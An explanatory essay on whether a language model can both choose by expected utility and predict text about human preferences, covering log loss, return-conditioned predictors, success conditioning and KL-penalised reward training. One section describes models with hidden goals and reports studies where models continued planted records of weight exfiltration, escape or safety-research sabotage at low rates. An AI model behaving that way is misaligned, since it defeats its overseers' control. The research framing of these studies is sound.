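# Whether one model can both choose actions by expected value and predict text about preferences

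## Choosing by expected value and predicting text: what each task asks

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train language models on very large collections of human writing, in which people often describe what they like, want and have chosen. These models now also act on people's behalf. Marks and Vollberg (2026) report in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated brokerage accounts. One system may therefore have to both predict what an investor would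 do with a sum of money and decide what to do with it.

Suppose option A pays 50 dollars for certain, and option B pays 100 dollars with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that in the text a model learned from, 70% of people offered this pair take A and 30% take B. A *chooser* selects the action with the highest expected utility by its own beliefs and utilities. If it values every dollar equally, it always takes B, which is worth 60 dollars on average, over A, which is worth 50. A *predictor* is trained to give each possible next piece of text the probability it has in the data. If it does this perfectly, it writes "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3, even though B has the higher expected value.

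### Expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the chooser likes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action a as

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and P_a(o) is its probability on the supposition that the chooser takes action a. With utility equal to money, option A comes to 1 × 50 = 50 and option B to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. The size of the gap makes no difference to the choice. If B were worth 50.01 dollars on average, the chooser would still take it every time.

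Utility need not equal money, however. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further coin is worth less to someone who already has many, so a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper should not. If utility is the square root of the dollars won, A becomes the better choice. Its utility is about 7.07, while B's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so someone with this utility function who maximises expected utility takes the sure 50 dollars every time. The 70% who take A may therefore be maximising expected utility, and nobody can call their choice a mistake without knowing something about their utilities.

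Where would one get that knowledge? The classic answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences between lotteries and asked when a utility function could represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four conditions, here for any options X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the chooser either prefers one of X and Y to the other or is indifferent between them.
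- Transitivity: if Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if Y is at least as good as X, it stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Continuity also lets us measure it. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1, the utility of 50 dollars is the chance of winning 100 dollars that the chooser finds exactly as good as 50 dollars in hand. Someone who names 0.5 values each dollar equally and will take option B, while someone who names 0.71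 has roughly the square-root utilities above and will take option A.

People disagree about how binding these conditions are. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a person who will swap X for Y, then Y for Z, and then pay a little to swap Z for X ends up with X again and less money. Independence is harder to defend. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no utility function fits both preferences, yet many people who hold both see nothing irrational in them. This is the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan,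 Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, in people or in AI systems.

An agent's preferences can fit a utility function without the agent having one. The theorem describes the pattern in a set of preferences, not the process that produced it. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out that an agent who can be represented as an expected utility maximiser can equally well be represented in other ways, as someone with odd beliefs who maximises something else. A table of stored answers that listed B in all the right places would also pass the test. This caution matters more than usual for language models, because they were trained on a great many answers.

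### Next-token prediction and log loss

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the first and largest phase of training, the model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty called the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce this penalty, and repeats the process over the whole collection of text.

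It may seem odd that a penalty that looks only at the token that occurred should lead to honest probabilities. The example shows why it does. The passage stops just before the person's choice, and the next token is "A" 70% of the time. If the model gives "A" the probability q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to "A" | Loss if "A" comes next | Loss if "B" comes next | Average loss |
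|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Raising q from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss a little the 70% of the time that "A" comes, but raises it a lot the other 30%. The slope of L is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, and L rises on both sides of that point. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the proof for any two-outcome case. Certainty in either answer makes the expected loss infinite. For example, a model that put all its probability on "B", as the money-maximising chooser does, would have an infinite loss the first time somebody took the 50 dollars.

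*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) sets out the general result that the average loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the true probabilities, which measures how unpredictable the data are. It is 0.61 here, and no predictor can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and about 0.15 in the row for 0.90.

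This calculation doesn't use dollar amounts. If option B's prize rose to 1,000 dollars and the people in the text still took A 70% of the time, the best prediction would stay at 0.7 while B's expected value rose to 600. The 70% is a frequency in a collection of text, among people who write about gambles or are written about, and not a fact about people in general. It also changes with the rest of the passage. After a sentence about a cautious saver, the best prediction for "A" might be 0.9.

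Real models only approximate the ideal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that matching the distribution of the training text exactly would take an impractical amount of data. But they also give a simple reason to expect good *calibration*, meaning that things the model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum and will push them in that direction. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining.

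### From probabilities to answers

Engineers call the step of picking a token from a list of probabilities *decoding*. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the predictor writes "A" in about 70% of runs. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it writes "A" every time. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before sampling. Lower temperatures sharpen them, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and higher temperatures flatten them. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70% chance of "A" becomes about 84%.

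Consistency alone is poor evidence of a preference, because greedy decoding makes a predictor give the more common answer every time. If that answer is "A", the sure money, the predictor will give it a thousand times out of a thousand. An observer could mistake it for a chooser that firmly prefers sure money, and its answers would fit square-root utilities.

Nearly every model the public uses has also gone through *post-training*, which follows training on text prediction and shapes the model's answers and actions. In much of it, people or programs score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This changes what counts as doing well. If the score were the money won in the example, a model that kept to its 70/30 mixture would average 53 dollars a round, and one that always took B would average 60. Kalai and colleagues describe the same pressure in ordinary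 tests. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always has the better expected score. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. These are expected-utility calculations with points in place of dollars. GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was also worse after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that uses rewards.

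So a present-day model has a history of both tasks, and what it writes after "I choose option" could owe something to either.

### Three questions for the same model

"What will this person choose?" is a request for a forecast, and in the example the best reply is "A, with probability 0.7". Psychologists and economists already ask language models this kind of question. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) uses them to forecast decisions between gambles described in words without exact numbers. Economists have also used expected utility theory to forecast choices, with mixed success, because people depart from it in many real situations and a good forecaster has to predict those departures.

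Working out which option has the higher expected value is arithmetic, and the answer doesn't depend on what people choose. Predicting what people choose is a separate task, though skill at one may help with the other. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a very small model, of about 10 million parameters, trained only on expected-value calculations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The researchers then tested how well the model's internal representations accounted for people's choices. The fit was best when the probabilities and amounts in the calculations occurred about as often as they do in the real world.

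The right answer to "Which do you choose?" depends on the model's utilities, and if it has none, it is unclear what would make an answer right. A model might reply "A" because it prefers safer options, because it made an arithmetic error, or because it is predicting what people would choose and phrasing the prediction in the first person. The wording of the prompt does not show which of these explanations is correct. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two states of the world, ask which it would prefer and require it to answer only "A" or "B". They class the reply as a stated preference. Marks and Vollberg offer a sure sum or an even gamble and count the reply as a choice, but neither team actually pays the model.

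Still, the replies to this question do not seem to copy human gambling. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, five of nine post-trained models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it had the higher expected value. That is closer to what an expected-value chooser would do than to a 70/30 split, although a model that treated each gamble as a homework problem would behave the same way.

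### Three meanings of "consistent"

Whether one model can do both tasks without contradicting itself depends on what counts as a contradiction, and people use "consistent" in at least three senses.

A model's choices may fit its own beliefs and utilities. If a model assigns a 0.6 chance to winning and its utility is linear in money, choosing A does not fit those beliefs and utilities. The section on whether language models' choices follow expected utility covers the evidence and how coherent the models' preferences are.

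A model's *stated preferences*, which it reports when someone asks, may or may not match its *revealed preferences*, the ones that best explain its choices. If a model says it is indifferent to risk and then takes the sure 50 dollars, the two don't match, whatever its utilities are. This question belongs to the section on whether what models say about their preferences matches what they do.

Finally, a model may or may not predict its own choices correctly. Suppose a model always takes B but, when asked what it will take, uses the human figures and gives A a probability of 0.7. Its forecast is badly wrong, even if its choices fit its utilities perfectly. The section on whether a system can predict its own choice while making it covers this case, including the worry that the forecast might interfere with the choice.

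A model can also give correct reports and forecasts about itself but choose wrongly. For example, it might value money dollar for dollar but always take A, say that it favours A and predict that it will take A. The forecast that 70% of people take A can also influence the model's own choice, so that it takes A because people do. This is a possible cause of inconsistency, not another meaning of it, and a separate section covers whether reading about other people's preferences changes a model's choices.

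There are three competing views of how the two tasks relate. The first is that they differ in structure, because choosing aims at valuable outcomes, prediction aims at accurate probabilities, and doing one well doesn't accomplish the other. The second is that they are the same calculation written in two ways, because a formula can convert utilities into choice probabilities and back. The third is that they occur at two levels of a single system, because a predictor that has to continue a story about a shrewd gambler must work out what the gambler would do, and so may come to contain a chooser.

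## The view that they are different tasks

People who hold this view begin their argument with what training rewards. The pseudonymous writer janus gave a widely discussed version of it in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about models trained only to predict text.

### What text prediction rewards

A model that chooses actions by expected value uses one ranking of outcomes for all its choices, but the text a model is trained to predict doesn't reflect any single ranking. A trial transcript, for example, contains speeches by the prosecution and the defence, and a model lowers its loss by predicting both, although the two lawyers want opposite verdicts. People also forget things, act from habit and miscalculate, so a model that always gave the best move for each person's goals would predict people poorly. And many tokens aren't anyone's attempt to achieve something. janus gives the example of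 the year in a timestamp, which a model needs knowledge of the world, but not a goal, to predict well.

The two tasks also treat uncertainty differently, because a predictor spreads its probability when what comes next is uncertain, while a maximiser still picks one option when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier choice between a sure 50 dollars and a gamble worth 60 on average, a chooser who values every dollar equally and takes the sure money with probability q has an expected value of 50q + 60(1 − q). This is a straight line, highest at q = 0. Any two options give a straight line, so mixing them has a lower expected value than always taking the better one, unless they tie. Average log loss is instead lowest between the two ends, at the 0.7 found earlier.

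janus also points to the absence of consequences. During pretraining, the next token is whatever the recorded text contains, no matter what the model predicted. The training program never samples the model's output and never scores what that output leads to. An agent that valued correct predictions for their own sake would have reasons to make text more predictable, to improve itself and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Pretraining rewards none of this, and janus would be very surprised to see it in a purely predictive model.

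This last argument is strongest for models that have had no post-training, because post-training often scores what a model writes.

### Does everything maximise something?

Critics reply that every system maximises something under some description. If a utility function assigns 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the system maximises it perfectly. This is true of a language model, but it is equally true of a stone lying still, so it does not show that either one chooses actions by expected value.

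janus grants the point and calls it trivial. A utility function is a good description only if it compresses the behaviour, that is, if it is shorter than a list of what the system does and still tells us what the system will do in new cases. "It values every dollar equally" does this for the money-maximising chooser, since those five words settle its answer to every gamble. The function in the critics' trick would need a separate entry for every passage of text, and whoever filled in the entries would have to know the predictions already.

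A better reply comes from a forum discussion titled *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, where a participant argues that a language model obviously has one, because a short function in its training code defines the best token as the most likely one. Others answer that this function is only the training signal. Once training ends, the model's weights stop changing, so its score can no longer affect what it does. The participant also describes the signal slightly wrong, since log loss rewards assigning accurate probabilities to tokens rather than picking the most likely one.

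Prediction can still be described as maximising expected utility if the predictor's action is the probability it reports and its utility is minus the log loss. When the predictor's probability for an outcome is 0.7, reporting 0.7 maximises expected utility, so it doesn't randomise over reports either. This is mathematically correct, but defenders of the view that the tasks are different can accept it, because this utility depends on the accuracy of the report and not on how much money anyone ends up with. The two tasks maximise different things, so a perfect score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

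### Asking a predictor for successful behaviour

A predictor might still produce good choices if asked to predict somebody who succeeds. Chen and colleagues built a system called Decision Transformer on this idea in 2021. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and learns from records of an agent's situations, actions and rewards. Given a situation and a *return*, which is the total reward that followed in the record, it predicts the action the agent took. To get a good action, the user enters a high target return, carries out the predicted action, subtracts any reward received from the target and repeats. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) quotes the original abstract as claiming that Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions", with no need to estimate how valuable each action is.

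Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The records contain each action equally often. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a return g is

P(action | g) = P(action) × P(g | action) / P(g).

The safe action never pays 10, so

P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

If a perfect predictor is asked which action came before a return of 10, it will name the gamble with certainty. This prediction is correct, because everybody who received 10 had gambled, but it is bad advice. The gamble earns 1 on average, while the safe action earns 5 and copying the mixture of actions in the records earns 3.

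Two groups analysed this failure in 2022. Paster, McIlraith and Ba, in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and another sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the plays that earned 1 came from the losing gamble. A predictor with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, however much data it has. They also proved that the targets a predictor can reliably reach are those where learning that the agent hit the target doesn't change the odds of anything outside the agent's control. "The return was 10" fails this condition because it turns a 10% chance of winning into a certainty.

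Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how far such a predictor can fall short even with unlimited data. Their guarantee has three conditions:

- From every starting situation, the target return occurs in the data with probability at least α.
- The world is nearly deterministic, so that an action leads to anything other than its usual reward and next situation with probability at most ε.
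- The target goes down by exactly the reward already received.

With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². Dividing the payoffs in the worked example by 10 gives ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and H = 1, so the bound is 2.2. This bound is uninformative because no return in the rescaled example exceeds 1, and the actual shortfall is 0.9. Without luck, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. A predictor whose target is the best achievable return then acts optimally, as long as that return occurs in the data.

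A lower target would also fix the worked example, since a predictor with a target of 5 takes the safe action. But whoever sets the target must already know that 5 is the best average available, which is what an expected-utility calculation is meant to find. Sometimes no target works. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' cases, the only possible targets are a win and a loss. With ε set to 0.1, a good action wins 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, while a bad action wins 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The winning records then contain both actions equally often (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). With a win as its target, the predictor therefore chooses each action half the time and wins half the time, when it could win 90% of the time by always choosing the good action.

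The same researchers also describe a world without chance in which the amount of data the method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. The method learns from whole records. Unlike methods that estimate the value of each step, it generally can't join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another.

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which sorts the records into groups that carry no information about luck. It labels each record with the average return of its group and trains the predictor on those labels. In the worked example, every gamble would carry the label 1, including the ones that returned 10, and a request for the highest label would produce the safe action. They compared ESPER with ordinary return targets and with conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of actions directly. The best possible average in each task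 is 1.

| Task | Predictor with a target return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER matches or beats the other methods in every environment because it averages over outcomes, which Decision Transformer does not do. Estimating values is the right idea in principle, but the Connect Four result shows that a method that does so can still perform worse than one that uses plain return targets.

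*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. When outcomes depend partly on chance, asking the model for a high return favours actions that occasionally do very well over actions that do better on average. Russo goes further by asking what this kind of prediction does optimise. He studies *success conditioning*, in which each record counts as a success or a failure and the model learns to imitate the actions in the successful ones. Developers use this method on language models when they sample many answers and train the model on those that score well.

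Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the proportional gain equals the variance of the success rates across actions divided by the square of their average. The result applies to payoffs if each record counts as a success with probability proportional to its return. In the worked example, a return of 5 counts as a success half the time and a return of 10 always does, so the safe action succeeds 50% of the time and the gamble 10%. Among the successes, safe actions outnumber gambles five to one. Imitating the successes raises the average return from 3 to 4.33, a gain of 44%, which matches the formula. A second round on fresh records raises the ratio to 25 to one and the average return to 4.85.

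The steps can be tiny, though. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the records, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A chooser who knew the rates would always take the better action and succeed 50.5% of the time. The guarantee also depends on how success is defined. Practitioners often count every return above some cutoff as a success. In Russo's simulation with 100 actions, moderately high cutoffs worked better than the proportional lottery, but very high ones favoured volatile actions with poor averages and made performance worse than before.

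This narrows the view without refuting it. Predicting success can move a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, towards the one a chooser would follow, and repeating the process can bring it close. But the values come from whoever defines success, because that person has to convert payoffs into successes in the right proportions. If they define success carelessly, equally accurate predictions will favour the gamble.

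Luck also matters less for text than for gambling. Russo notes that writing is deterministic in the sense that adding the same tokens to the same passage always produces the same result. An answer that earned a high score from a fixed grader will earn it again. Chance matters more when the text is an order to buy shares or a message to a person whose reply nobody can predict.

### Telling a predictor from an agent

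If the tasks differ, we should be able to tell from a model's behaviour which one it is doing. AI alignment researchers have proposed several tests. Their hardest case is a pair of models that both behave well during training. One has a hidden goal and is waiting for a chance to pursue it, while the other has no such goal but predicts what a model with one would do. The two might produce the same words in any one conversation.

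Information about other AI systems should distinguish a model that pursues its own hidden goal from one that predicts a system with a hidden goal. If both were given convincing proof that most AI systems with hidden goals end up wanting some particular thing, X, the first would have little reason to change what it wants, while the second should start predicting a system that wants X. Hidden goals are hard to measure, so a more practical test is to tell a model how most helpful assistants behave in some situation and measure how much its behaviour changes. A model that is predicting helpful assistants should change more than one that is trying to help, though the model trying to help will also change somewhat, because what other helpful assistants do is evidence about what helps. The test can therefore rank models but can't establish which kind a single model is, and it fails if the model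 doesn't believe the information.

A predictor's samples should also vary as much as the population it predicts. Suppose researchers set a trap that would fool 1% of models with hidden goals. An actual model with hidden goals is one member of that population, so it has a 99% chance of avoiding the trap. A predictor of the whole population should fall for it in about 1% of samples. The chance that at least one of n samples falls for the trap is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 samples and over 99% for 500. This assumes that each sample is drawn independently from the population, and that the actual model responds to the trap the same way every time.

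The easiest way to test whether a model is choosing actions or predicting text is to fill its prompt with examples of it behaving badly and let it continue. An agent with good aims should go back to behaving well, whatever it has done before, while a predictor should infer that the text is about a badly behaved agent and continue it in the same way.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly that inference can work. Say a predictor starts with a 1% probability that the text concerns a bad agent, and each bad act is ten times as likely from a bad agent as from a good one. After one act the probability is about 9%, after two 50% and after three 91%. (Whether a chooser should treat its own past actions as evidence in this way is a matter for the section on self-prediction.)

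Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used 500 synthetic records of AI agents doing seriously harmful things, such as copying out their own weights, sabotaging research or taking data without permission. They cut each record off late in the misconduct, presented the earlier turns as the tested model's own and asked for the next step. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 92%. Older models continued more often. The researchers also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which found that the model generally continued an escape attempt once it believed it had begun one.

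The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports tests of four Claude models with and without a history that already contained sabotage. Without that history, none of the models sabotaged anything. With it, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

These rates are far below what the simple calculation above implies for a predictor, and for three of the four models they are above the zero that a well-meaning agent should score. Recent models may be mostly agents with a trace of the predictor left in them, but a predictor could also produce low rates if it recognised that the history was not its own. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the planted turns, it disowned 88% of the records, and a predictor that attributes the misconduct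 to somebody else would not be expected to continue it. The rates are also hard to interpret because the UK researchers found that all four models could tell the tests from real use when asked.

The other difficulty is that a predictor may start out more confident that the assistant in the text is good. If post-training has left it with a one-in-a-million probability that the assistant is bad, and each bad act multiplies the odds by ten, it takes six bad acts to reach even odds. After a short bad record, the predictor would therefore go back to good behaviour, as an agent would. Testing whether longer or more convincing records eventually make the model behave badly would distinguish the two, but this can't be determined from either set of figures.

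Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, come closer, because they kept the bad text fixed and changed only its role. They put sets of eight harmful answers, giving reckless advice about money or extreme sports, in the prompt either as the assistant's earlier replies or as documents to consult. Then they asked 64 broad questions, many on quite different subjects. With the documents, under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers were harmful. The share was 30 percentage points higher for money and 32 points higher for sports when the same text appeared as earlier replies.

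One would expect this of a predictor, which should learn about the world from a document and about the speaker from the speaker's own words. But when the researchers told the model to keep the style and attitude of the documents with the money advice, the share of harmful answers to the broad questions rose from 0% to 68%, so following instructions, whether stated or implied, may explain part of the gap. Several other recent models showed no gap. Models with broadly similar training differ greatly on whatever the test measures, so it seems unlikely that either "predictor" or "agent" describes them all.

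### Keeping the tasks apart by design

Someone who accepts this view can build a system with separate parts for prediction and choice. In the simplest design, the predictor estimates what return follows each action, rather than which action came before a return of 10. In the worked example, it predicts a certain return of 5 for the safe action and a 0.1 probability of a return of 10 for the other. A few lines of code then calculate the expected values and pick the safe action. Both kinds of prediction draw on the same records, but only predictions of returns give the probabilities that the expected-utility formula needs, and only if the records show what an action causes, not merely what tends to accompany it.

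Another predictor from 2021, the Trajectory Transformer, already worked somewhat like this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish it from Decision Transformer because it plans by searching the futures it predicts for a good course of action. A language model could also help with the utilities by comparing pairs of outcomes, as in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues.

The main gain from separating the tasks is that people can inspect the parts. They can check the probabilities against what later happens. They can make the system more cautious, without retraining anything, by replacing a utility that is linear in dollars with the square root of dollars. The step that picks the action is ordinary arithmetic, so people can see what it maximizes.

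An expected-value calculation can only compare actions that someone has listed, and with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps there are 10^20 plans to compare. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also favors overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and each estimate is wrong by 1, up or down at random. The highest estimate will be 6 more than 99.9% of the time, so the system will nearly always overestimate the value of the action it chooses. A text predictor is also a doubtful source of probabilities because, as janus points out, its training rewards realistic text rather than true text. Asked how likely a business is to survive, it may give the odds that people tend to write down.

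A more speculative proposal uses two predictors. It borrows from the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which treats actions as events with their own probabilities. One model learns the probability P(E) of an event E. The other learns S(E), sometimes called *shouldness*, which is the sum of probability times utility over the outcomes in E. The expected utility of E is then S(E)/P(E). In the worked example, the safe action has P = 0.5 and S = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so its expected utility is 5. The gamble has P = 0.5 and S = 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, so its expected utility is 1.

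The proposal is attractive because developers could train both models with much the same methods, and because, for positive utilities, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between two log scores. But if the first model assigns far too low a probability to some strange sequence of words, the ratio, and so the sequence's estimated value, will be far too high. The proposal, which is still a sketch, therefore needs a way to keep the system close to ordinary text.

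Under the strictest separation, the model answers questions about what would follow from each action, and a person reads the answers and decides. No part of the machine then selects outcomes, but waiting for the person slows decisions down, which is hard to accept in share trading, where a decision may have to come within a second. The person also considers only the actions they thought to ask about. If they ask the model to suggest some, they are again asking a predictor what a successful person would do.

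## The view that they are one calculation written in two ways

People who hold this view rely on a formula that turns a prediction into a choice. It starts from a *reference policy*, which might be a text predictor or a model of how people behave, and shifts probability towards actions that bring more reward. A single number controls the size of the shift, from no change to what an expected-value chooser would do.

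### Reward minus the cost of departing from a prediction

Suppose we want a policy π that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which we used earlier to compare stated probabilities with true ones. Here it is the average, over actions drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's probability under π and its probability under π₀. If the reference takes B 30% of the time, a policy that always takes B has a divergence of ln(1/0.3) = 1.20. The divergence is infinite if the new policy sometimes takes an action that the reference never takes.

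The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and β is the price of one unit of divergence. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(a) in J, the reference policy cancels and leaves

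J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π*(a)).

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of actions and traces the result to earlier work on control.

In the running example, A is worth 50 dollars and B is worth 60 on average, and the reference is the predictor that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula becomes

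π*(B) = 0.3 exp(60/β) / (0.7 exp(50/β) + 0.3 exp(60/β)).

| β, in dollars | Probability of B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.30 | 53.0 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 59.8 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 60 |

At β = 10, leaving the prediction unchanged scores 53, with no divergence penalty. Always taking B has an expected value of 60 and a divergence penalty of 12, so it scores 48. The best policy takes B 54% of the time. Its expected value is 55.4 and its penalty is 1.2, so it scores 54.2.

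The reference has a lasting influence unless β is very small. An action with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to become as likely as all the other actions combined. An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

### CICERO

Meta used this formula in CICERO, a 2022 system that played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Imitating people produces mediocre play. Maximising expected value on the assumption that opponents play perfectly also works badly, because a player needs allies, and human allies don't play that way. CICERO's planner therefore predicted human moves from the board and the conversation, then favoured moves with high expected value but penalised divergence from that prediction. It did this for every player over repeated rounds,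 since the value of a move depends on what the others do.

Meta's team reported in *Science* that over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results show that the mixture can work in a hard game with real people, but not how much the formula contributed, because CICERO also relied on a dialogue model and on filters that removed bad messages. Its value estimates came from a separately trained component, so someone who thinks the tasks are different could fairly cite CICERO as a system that keeps prediction and evaluation apart and combines them at the end.

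### Reward as evidence

Language models support the view better, because reward training changes the predictor itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a penalty for divergence from the model they started with, so the objective is the same as the one above, with whole answers as the actions.

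Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this process amounts to updating a belief. The original model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. With β = 10, B's extra 10 dollars multiply the odds of B to A by e, or about 2.7, raising them from 3:7 to about 8.2:7. An observation 2.7 times as likely under B as under A would change the odds by the same factor.

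Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that, without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, or splits it among answers that tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model wouldn't help. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarising, dialogue and other tasks. They also point to methods that bring a model close to a target distribution without maximising any expected reward, and that work about as well as the usual recipe. They conclude that the usual recipe succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

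That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates the Bayesian result but adds that, in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence in real training runs. The formula describes the best possible result of the training objective, which a real network may not reach or be able to represent.

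Still, the formula makes a useful prediction about models that have had both kinds of training. Suppose a predictor answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the share of correct answers rises to 65%. But if the predictor worded its correct answers one way four times as often as another, the trained model would keep that ratio, because both wordings earn the same reward. The model has become more like a chooser about correctness but remains a predictor about wording. Since deployed models typically go through both text prediction and reward training, whether a model is a predictor or a chooser may depend on which feature of its output one asks about.

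*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes reasoning models the same way, as instruction-following models with their probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β). This reweighting should damage calibration, because it moves probabilities away from the frequencies in the data. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) report in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that training with automatically checkable rewards hurts calibration, which agrees with the earlier finding about GPT-4.

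### Running the formula backwards

The formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(a) = β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a constant.

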